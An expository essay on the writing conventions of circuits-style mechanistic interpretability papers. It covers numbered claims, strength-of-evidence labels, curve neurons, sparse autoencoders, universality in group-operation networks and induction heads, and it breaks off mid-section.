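# Writing conventions of circuits-style papers in mechanistic interpretability

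## What circuits-style papers are and what a writing convention can change

Circuits-style papers are research articles about the inner workings of neural networks, written in a style that developed in the online journal Distill in 2020 and that researchers at the AI company Anthropic have continued since 2021. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. People choose how to train a network, but they don't write the algorithm it learns, which is encoded in millions or billions of numbers called weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

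Five writing conventions make these papers easy to recognise. Authors number their main claims, so that a reader can accept one and reject another. They label individual claims with the strength of the evidence, using short tags such as "Medium, Correlational". They include separate sections for limitations, open questions and methods that failed. They put definitions, qualifications and asides in margin notes, which appear beside the text or when the reader hovers over a mark. They also publish short, informal research notes, which they mark as less settled than a paper. None of these conventions is specific to neural networks, so other fields could adopt them, though what they might do for a field depends on what it lacks.

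### Four technical terms

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually with a single neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons in one layer). The standard examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron in the family responds to the same curve at a different angle.

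A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the weights between them, that carries out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars. Window features excite it when they appear at the top of its field of view, and wheel features excite it when they appear at the bottom. These features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit. Olah and colleagues used the word for any such piece of the network, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a stricter definition, in which a circuit is the smallest piece responsible for a given task. Under this later definition, calling something a circuit makes a causal claim.

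One way to check such a claim is ablation, in which the researcher removes or blanks a component and sees what the network then does worse. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron in a language model that activates strongly on the word "blue" and barely at all elsewhere. That pattern is only a correlation. If a researcher blanks the neuron and the model still predicts "blue" as well as before, either the neuron did not matter or another component has compensated for its loss.

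Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a long list. Applied to the layer containing that neuron, a good SAE would have separate features for cat faces and car fronts, and would activate only those that fit the image. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large language models this way, although Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may be illusory or play no causal role.

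### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill's founders started the journal because they thought the ordinary machine learning paper was poorly suited to some kinds of work. In *Distill*, their announcement of the journal, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that existing venues could not publish interactive diagrams and that work without a venue did not count as a real academic contribution. According to the journal's front page, researchers who rush to meet conference deadlines write less clearly and leave their readers with extra work, which Distill called "research debt".

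Distill told prospective authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Distill (2018), an editorial written when the journal had only 12 papers, reported that mentoring could take the volunteer editors 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors also worried that such high expectations gave authors a reason to hold back early results until the work had matured.

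The Circuits thread, which opened in March 2020, deliberately set a lower standard for publication. A thread was a collection of short articles and critical commentary on one narrow topic, with an open chat channel. Distill explained on the thread's home page that the natural unit of publication seemed to be a short paper on a single circuit or a small family of features, an unusual and small topic by the norms of machine learning. It said readers should treat the contents as "early stage exploratory research". Authors already in the thread decided what else to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. The editors acknowledged that the whole format might turn out to be terrible. The thread produced nine articles in a little over a year.

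In July 2021 the journal Distill announced a hiatus that became permanent, citing burnout among its volunteers and a loss of faith in the journal as a format (Distill, 2021). The editors thought most articles would do better as self-published web pages. They doubted how well peer review catches errors, and they found that informal comments from colleagues were often faster and more useful. Olah helped draft the announcement. He also co-wrote the first big paper, published in December 2021, on the site that followed Distill, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In a short note about the project, the team explains that with Distill gone, they would simply make websites.

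Elhage and colleagues kept the same tone, calling their steps "very preliminary". They studied transformers, the networks behind modern language models, but only ones with at most two layers and without one of the two main kinds of component. They called their lack of progress on that missing kind a major weakness. *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the talks that accompanied the paper, warned viewers that the thinking was rough and errors were very possible. The site is still active. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of its feed, lists a May 2026 paper on training Anthropic's model Claude to put its internal states into words.

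The journal itself did not carry over. Distill sent articles to outside reviewers, and if an author would not deal with a serious problem, its moderators could display the problem in the margin of the published article. The Circuits thread was already partly outside this system because it had a lighter admission procedure. On a company's own website, the authors decide which doubts to print, so a hedge that an editor might once have demanded is now optional.

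### A field without agreed tests

Olah and colleagues' second reason for thinking the usual paper did not fit concerned judgement more than layout. They drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared understanding of what to study and how. Before a field has one, its members struggle to be productive. Interpretability looked pre-paradigmatic to Olah and colleagues. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to tell a good result from a bad one.

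People trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark that would score each interpretability method. People from human-computer interaction wanted user studies, which measure whether an explanation helps the person who receives it. Olah and colleagues objected that such tests tend to measure whether a method is useful, when the question should be whether its results are true. A user might like an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model works. For example, Barez and colleagues mention techniques for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision, some of which turned out to be insensitive to the classifier's own parameters.

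*Zoom In* proposed natural science as the model instead. The researcher studies the network as a biologist studies an organism, making empirical claims that can be falsified. Circuits suit this approach because they are small. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, and a wrong prediction is evidence against their explanation. But a true statement about a dozen features falls far short of explaining how the model behaves. Olah and colleagues hoped that enough of these small statements would eventually add up to larger ones.

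This is a good answer to the question of which test should count, but a claim can stay falsifiable for years without anyone running the test. One of the essay's main examples is a circuit in which separate pathways handle dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right before a later neuron combines them. The essay leaves the weight-editing experiment on that circuit for a future article.

The field still has no agreed way to judge its results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people still often describe it as pre-paradigmatic. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it "largely a qualitative science", a description that some circuits authors would accept and defend. Barez and colleagues count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems and find that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the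 results seem intuitively plausible. The conventions therefore developed and persisted in a field where readers had no agreed test and had to rely on what authors chose to disclose.

### Two communities, one subject

Some researchers who studied the insides of language models wrote differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace a split between the circuits community and an older academic one in natural language processing (NLP). Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, the pixel-highlighting pictures that dominated work on image models at the time. That distinction was real in computer vision, but in 2021 the circuits researchers moved to language models, where NLP researchers had been publishing analyses since 2016. The NLP researchers had also had a popular workshop since 2018 and a track at their main conference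 since 2020.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums such as LessWrong, chat servers and invitation-only workshops instead of publishing it there. Some people in the surrounding AI safety community argued against publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academics did not know the newcomers' community existed, and when its papers did reach conferences, academics complained of reinvented methods and missing citations. People also came to use the word "mechanistic" in different ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four, from a strict use that requires a claim about causes to a loose one that covers all interpretability research, and they observe that one common use describes who wrote a paper rather than what is in it.

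The conventions did little to prevent this quarrel. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, said they did not claim their conceptual points were new and noted that many already appeared in other papers. This honest hedge keeps readers from misplacing credit, but it does not identify the earlier work.

Meanwhile, academic researchers had tightened their requirements while still writing conference papers in the usual style. One of their main tools was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Critics then showed that, without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Later researchers added baselines and limited the complexity of probes.

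The two communities have since drawn closer, and Saphra is one of the authors of the survey by Barez and colleagues.

### Readability and evidential standard

The story of the probes is about an evidential standard, meaning what a community requires before it accepts a claim, as shown by what it tests, rejects and withdraws. Readability is how quickly and correctly a reader can tell what a paper says, including what it does not claim. Distill's editors separated the two in their reviewer worksheet. Under communication, reviewers scored from 1 to 5 how readable an article was, given the difficulty of its topic. Under scientific correctness, they scored whether the evidence supported the claims and how easy the results would be to replicate or falsify. One item combined the two, with reviewers judging whether an article examined its limitations critically and how easily a lay person would understand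 them. A limitations section can serve either purpose, so it is hard to tell from the text alone what a convention has achieved.

Better readability and a higher evidential standard have different signs, though. If a convention improves readability, people who have read the paper should be able to restate its main claim correctly, including its limits, and second-hand summaries should keep the hedges. If it raises the evidential standard, authors should have narrowed or withdrawn some claims after someone tested them, or reviewers should now insist on experiments that were once optional. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point to a case of testing. A well-known 2023 paper identified a circuit in the language model GPT-2 by activation patching, which means copying internal activations from one run of a model into another. A year later, other researchers showed that a form of patching can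 pick out a direction on which the behaviour does not depend. That check is evidence about the field's standards, regardless of how clearly the 2023 paper was written.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A researcher is drafting a paper on neuron 212 of a small language model. She has collected the twenty sentences that activate the neuron most strongly, and all contain the word "blue". Halfway down a long paragraph, she writes that the model uses neuron 212 to represent blue.

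Suppose she revises only the writing. The paper now opens with "Claim 1: neuron 212 activates on the word 'blue'", followed by the label "weak, correlational" and a margin note where she admits she has not looked at what else activates the neuron. Any reader can repeat the claim accurately, but the evidence is still twenty sentences.

Or suppose she leaves the unclear paragraph alone and goes back to the model. She blanks neuron 212 on 5,000 sentences about colours, does the same with a hundred randomly chosen neurons, and finds that blanking neuron 212 hurts the model's predictions of "blue" no more than blanking the others. She then deletes the claim that the model uses the neuron. The paragraph is still as hard to read, but it no longer includes a claim that failed a test.

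One scrupulous author can't raise the standard alone. Her colleagues also have to stop accepting the twenty-sentence version from anyone. The rewritten paper could help, because a sceptical colleague who sees "weak" printed next to a bare claim knows exactly which experiment to run. But the colleague has to run it, and the author has to accept the result if it contradicts her claim.

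## Numbered claims and the arguments listed under them

A numbered claim is a statement about how neural networks work that a paper numbers, sets apart from the surrounding text and then defends. Numbered claims resemble the contributions listed near the start of many machine learning papers, but a contribution is something the authors did. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists two contributions, both methods for studying SAEs. The only way to refute that list is to show that someone else invented the methods first. But the first numbered claim in *Zoom In*, "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks", could be false even if every experiment in the essay went exactly as described.

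In a circuits-style paper, each claim has its own heading, followed by the evidence for it, so a reader can see which experiment is supposed to support which claim. Papers with contribution lists also make claims about networks, but without this layout. Leask and colleagues, for example, write in their abstract that SAEs miss features and that the features they find can often be broken down further.

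### Three claims modelled on cell theory

Olah and colleagues took the format from biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. He said that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept both. He also said that cells form freely, much as crystals do, which turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even if it might fail like Schwann's third claim, and they offered three "speculative" claims of their own:

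1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

Numbering the three claims in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" helps because they are partly independent. The second claim, about circuits, depends on the first, about features, because circuits consist of features. But the third claim, universality, could fail alone, since every network could have understandable features without any two networks sharing them. "Zoom In" says that circuits research could survive the failure of universality, but not of the other two claims. It also acknowledges that others had already suggested versions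 of the first and third claims.

Schwann is a flattering precedent because two of his three claims were right, but his example does show why numbering claims is useful. Biologists could reject his claim that cells form like crystals and keep the other two.

### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

The essay's most detailed evidence concerns the curve neurons in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that often accompanies curves in photographs. Four of the arguments are based on what makes the neurons fire, and three are based on the weights.

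1. Feature visualisation. An optimiser adjusts an image to make the neuron fire, and the result is reliably a curve. Everything in the image is there because it increased the firing, so curves can't simply be a bystander.
2. Dataset examples. The photographs that make the neuron fire most strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that make it fire moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. This rules out a neuron that responds to curves only in artificial images, and it would expose a second common trigger.
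3. Synthetic examples. The researchers made images of curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near the expected angle and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners, so they are not general line or corner detectors.
4. Joint tuning. As the researchers rotated a photograph that made one neuron fire, that neuron gradually stopped and the next one in the family started. If each neuron had been detecting some unrelated thing, there would be no reason for this handover.
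5. Feature implementation. The weights leading into a curve neuron amount to a method for detecting curves. Earlier detectors for similar angles excite it at each point along the curve, and detectors for opposing angles inhibit it. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause of firing, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights.
6. Feature use. The later neurons that rely on the curve neurons detect things like circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This rules out a response to curves that the rest of the network ignores.
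7. Handwritten circuits. The researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. An explanation with an essential step missing would probably have failed here.

"Zoom In" allows that the neurons might also fire for some other kind of image, but concludes that any such triggers must be rare or weak. It suggests that the evidence meets the standards of neuroscience, where several of these tests originated. Because the arguments are listed separately, a reader who distrusts feature visualisation can disregard that argument and judge the other six.

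*Zoom In* lists seven arguments under "Claim 1", which is about neural networks in general, but all seven are about one family of neurons, curve detectors. The paper says that the tests behind these arguments, with some changes, also work for neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. For higher-level neurons, such as one that detects dog heads from any angle, some of the tests take much more effort. The paper bases its statement that the typical neuron or direction is understandable on thousands of hours spent looking at neurons, which a reader cannot check. Listing seven arguments under the claim can therefore make it look better supported than it is.

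### The search for the fundamental unit

The first claim had known exceptions from the start, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues allowed for this by defining features as directions, with a single neuron as the simplest case. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. It used SAEs to look for better units, and some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would recover a network's true features.

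Leask and colleagues tested that hope. "Fundamental unit" could mean several things, so they first had to set a criterion. They called a set of units canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones).

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They then added features from an SAE with 1,536 features, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. If this improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, the added feature must have contained information the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 features, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in the smaller SAE, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". (Lin and Liu, discussing the result, put the share at about a third.) When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a close match, so the gap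 was mostly due to size.

A larger SAE doesn't solve this problem, because larger SAEs fail the test of atomicity. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

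Leask and colleagues found this happening in practice. They trained a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 features of another SAE. The second SAE broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. They also gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original features.

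These results count against SAEs as a way to find fundamental units, but they don't rule out such units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist. They studied only two language models and think SAEs may still be useful tools. Lin and Liu point out that earlier SAE papers relied on completeness and atomicity without stating them as assumptions, so the researchers could not hedge against those assumptions failing. The numbered claim in *Zoom In* was explicit, but it had the same gap because it did not define "fundamental".

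Other evidence counts against the claim that features correspond to directions. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that a group of SAE features in GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a cycle. A cycle needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction can contain it. One could save the claim by treating each direction in the cycle as a separate feature, but then a feature would no longer match what a person would want to understand.

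### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups returned to the neuron, the unit that *Towards Monosemanticity* had rejected. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons, which are in its MLP layers, give as sparse a description of its computation as SAE features do. They used this finding to trace circuits directly through neurons.

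In October Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that took back part of the earlier paper. *Zoom In* had described a car neuron whose signal seemed to spread, in the next layer, across neurons that mainly detected dogs. It called this superposition and suggested that networks do it deliberately to save neurons. Cammarata now says he and his co-authors misread the circuit. If the network had been storing the car signal among the dog neurons, later neurons should have read it back out, and none did. He adds that this was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw.

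*Zoom In* did not make superposition one of its numbered claims. It raised the idea in the third example under the second claim, saying that the circuit "suggests" polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate. Yet according to Cammarata, evidence of this kind convinced much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that researchers first had to untangle them with a tool like an SAE. Numbering the claims did not lead readers to scrutinize the statement that ended up mattering most.

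Cammarata also offers a new estimate from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and explains in a note that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single thing.

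In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) added evidence from a different kind of measurement. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helps produce the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics, but the neuron adds the same name each time.

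This result is compatible with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it concerns what a neuron does rather than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful, and found that they generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

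The first claim in *Zoom In*, that features correspond to directions, still stands, but mainly because of its wording. Neurons and SAE features are both directions, so the claim fits both the 2023 rejection of neurons as the right units and the 2026 return to them. It was therefore little help in deciding between the two.

### Universality in very small networks

The third claim had the least evidence. Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image models, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, and in models trained on a different set of photographs. They explained that a proper test would involve characterising some features carefully, finding them in many models, and showing that the same weights connect them. Finding neurons that fire together across models isn't enough, because a detector for fur and a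 detector for dogs will often fire on the same pictures.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) attempted such a test in *A Toy Model of Universality*, although they described universality as something *Zoom In* had already demonstrated in image models. They distinguished strong universality, in which all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which models follow shared principles but differ in the details.

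The networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The main example was the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing both.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks solve this with matrices. Each rearrangement a can be assigned a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying the matrices for two rearrangements gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). To score a possible answer c, the network would compute the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ then leaves everything where it was. There are several basic ways to assign the matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection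 of them.

They listed four lines of evidence that their main network worked this way:

1. Two of the six non-trivial representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only that part of the scores, the network's test loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%.
2. The input and output weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number that those two representations need.
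3. The researchers could extract the matrix ρ(ab) from the activations of the hidden neurons.
4. Ablating the parts that the explanation required destroyed the network's performance. Ablating the rest did no harm and often helped.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks with other architectures, groups and random starting points. All seemed to use the same general algorithm, but they varied in how many representations they learned, which ones, and in what order. The researchers took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. If they were right, studying one network closely would not reveal which circuits similar networks had learned.

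A year later, Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and kind of network and described a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth position. If the correct answer is outside the set, the neuron raises the scores of the answers outside it. Together, many neurons would narrow the possible answers to one.

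*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explains how both papers could seem right. Each had identified a real property of individual neurons, and every network Wu and colleagues examined had both. Neither paper had fully explained how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the step that multiplies the matrices as a black box, and Stander and colleagues had left many possible choices of output weights open. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves. Both earlier papers had missed this structure, which accounts for both properties.

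To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a computer program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. A program can always do this by trying every input, but a correct explanation should let it skip most of that work. On 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, while a program built from Stander and colleagues' explanation never guaranteed more than zero. The new explanation also failed for about half the networks, and Wu and colleagues say they understand only the other half.

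Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments, which changed parts of the network, on a network where Stander and colleagues' explanation could not be correct, and the results still supported it. Listing several successful tests under a claim therefore adds little if a rival explanation would pass them too. Of the seven arguments about curve neurons, the handwritten circuit is closest to what Wu and colleagues did, because setting the weights by hand requires specifying every step of the mechanism.

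Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 paper, acknowledges the problem in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). He recalls that he came up with the algorithm before the main evidence arrived and felt very confident when the evidence fitted. Later work showed that the networks were doing something different that also involved representations. He uses the case to warn that even a complex prediction can come true for the wrong reasons.

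The dispute raises doubts about the claim that researchers can rigorously understand circuits, because two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of even tiny networks doing a task with a complete mathematical description. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example and proposes a public system that would record which experiments, assumptions and other claims each claim depends on.

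The outcome for universality was a little better than it had looked in 2023. Wu and colleagues explained why networks learn some representations more often than others of the same dimension. One representation needs at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit and another at least 100, and networks learn the first much more often. Individual networks still differ, so strong universality fails on this task, but the differences are less arbitrary than they seemed. This finding may not carry over to large language models.

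### Claims that are also advice

Olah and colleagues wrote that their claims were both empirical and normative, meaning that they describe what networks are like and recommend a useful way to understand them. So if an experiment shows that features are not the fundamental unit, a defender can answer that it is still useful to think in terms of features, and no experiment could then count against the claim.

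One reply is that the advice depends on the facts, as "Zoom In" showed in the case of universality. If the claim is true, the paper said, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they should concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year. Chughtai and colleagues similarly wrote that if universality fails, researchers should put less effort into toy models and more into automated methods that work directly on the models people use. A failed test would change what researchers should do, so it would count against both the factual half of the claim and the advice.

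This reply works well for universality and less well for features. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that looked like failed tests. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. As the objection would predict, many researchers responded by looking for features in other directions, and few treated the results as evidence that networks might not have understandable features at all.

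In hindsight, the researchers may have been right to persist, since Cammarata now attributes much of the apparent mess to weak tools. But they couldn't use the claim to tell a weak tool from a false hypothesis. To do that, they would have needed to state in advance what share of a network they should be able to explain and how to measure it.

### Smaller claims with numbers in them

Stating claims explicitly has since become standard advice. Nanda, who also co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, tells authors to build a paper around one to three specific claims and use everything else to support them, mainly because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences and the author should choose which ones. He also warns that authors looking for a neat story can be tempted to ignore results that contradict it, and he recommends that they spend a lot of time trying to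 find flaws in their own arguments.

Nanda distinguishes several strengths of claim, and the evidence has to match the strength of the claim. An existence proof shows that something happens at least once, so one trustworthy example is enough. A systematic claim is that it happens across a wide range of cases, and a guarantee is that it always happens. The car circuit in *Zoom In* was at most an existence proof of superposition, but much of the field treated it as support for a systematic claim.

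Two of the 2026 papers on neurons follow this kind of advice. Shone and Dunlap take three common objections to studying neurons and answer them with three numbered findings. Their section headings are full sentences, such as "Few neurons add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once", so the table of contents works as a list of claims. (The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.)

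*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay from the same company, Goodfire, begins with three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be hopeless to study. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might respond to such a wide range of inputs that no short description covers them, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires. The researchers then tested each possibility in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

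On neurons' roles, they found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others, although they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic. Their written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, which is usually easy to tell apart from a passage on the neuron's topic.

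These claims are far narrower than "features are the fundamental unit", and other people could test them quickly. Eighteen days after the Goodfire paper appeared, inneratom-ai (2026), a group posting on the forum LessWrong for the first time, checked its sparsity result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group kept Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

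The group also looked at the model Goodfire used, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons and to one block that is always active. Goodfire left the always-active block out of its test. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%.

Both results are compatible with what Tigges and colleagues measured, but they limit what a reader can conclude from it. An explanation that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons for every word is hard to follow even if each neuron is easy to describe. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next, but will first have to decide what counts as one job.

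## Statements of how strong the evidence is

Numbering a paper's claims separates them, but it also makes them look equally firm. *Zoom In* gives its claim about universality the same kind of heading as its claim about features, although it has far less evidence for universality. A strength-of-evidence label next to a claim shows how strong the authors think their evidence is. In the label "Medium, Correlational", "Medium" is their rating of the evidence and "Correlational" is the kind of evidence they have.

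Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) built *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* around labels like this one. Other researchers have since tested the paper's main hypothesis, so we can see how accurate the labels were.

### Induction heads and the in-context learning score

An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs", the induction head finds the word that followed "Mrs" last time and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". It makes B more likely after any sequence of the form A B … A.

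Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each token, so that in "Mrs Dursley", "Dursley" carries a mark meaning "comes after Mrs". The induction head attends to tokens with that mark. A transformer with one layer has no earlier head to make the mark, so it can't form induction heads.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but did not define them exactly. Olsson and colleagues later defined them by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. During the second appearance, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's predicted probability (copying). The sequence has to be random because in ordinary text a head could do well by copying any plausible earlier word.

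The paper's hypothesis concerned in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues defined as a model's improvement at prediction as it gets further into a text. Their score for it was the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative for a model that benefits from context, but the researchers usually give only its size. In trained models with more than one layer, it was about 0.4 nats (a unit of information). They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" and found that other positions led to the same conclusions.

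Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, a model might see three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth. Olsson and colleagues preferred the broader measure because it didn't depend on which tasks they picked, but they acknowledged that it didn't isolate any particular ability.

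### The grid

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. They split this into a modest sub-claim, that the heads contribute some of it, and an ambitious one, that they contribute the majority. They judged each sub-claim separately for three classes of model: small attention-only transformers, small transformers with MLP layers, and large models.

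| | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes some | Strong, Causal | Strong, Causal | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic |
| Contributes the majority | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal | Medium, Correlational |

The grid summarises six arguments, each of which has a smaller grid of its own. It shows at a glance that the evidence weakens towards the bottom right, where the hypothesis is most interesting. The evidence came from 34 transformers, saved repeatedly during training, and from more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. The researchers ran no ablations on the models they called full-scale, because the computation needed for a complete set grows faster than the size of the model. The word "Causal" therefore never appears in the column for large models.

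The researchers expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and also hoped to "establish a norm of reporting it even when it is not fully conclusive". The labels make this proposal reasonable, because publishing weak evidence is safe only if readers can recognise it.

### The six arguments

The argument from timing is that induction heads form in the same narrow window of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in which the in-context learning score rises sharply. The overall loss curve also has a visible bump there. This happened in every model with more than one layer, and over 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in the window. Olsson and colleagues labelled the argument "Medium, Correlational" in all six cells, because models might be learning to combine heads across layers in general at that moment, which would produce induction heads and other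 mechanisms together.

To go beyond correlation, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" changes the model architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by checking a vector called a key at each earlier token. The paper replaces the key kⱼ at position j with a blend of that key and the previous one, σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁, where the model learns α and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The blend lets a single layer use information about preceding tokens that normally requires two layers. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they hadn't done before, and deeper models developed it earlier. The paper rates this argument "Medium, Interventional" for small models and "Weak, Interventional" for large ones, where the change makes less difference.

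"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gets its strongest evidence from ablations. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning, so the paper gives the label "Strong, Causal" to both sub-claims, that induction heads account for some in-context learning and that they account for most of it. For small models with MLPs, the label for the second sub-claim drops to "Medium, Causal" because in-context learning can also come from heads and MLPs working together, and removing one head at a time doesn't show how much each contributes. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially the sum of the heads' contributions.

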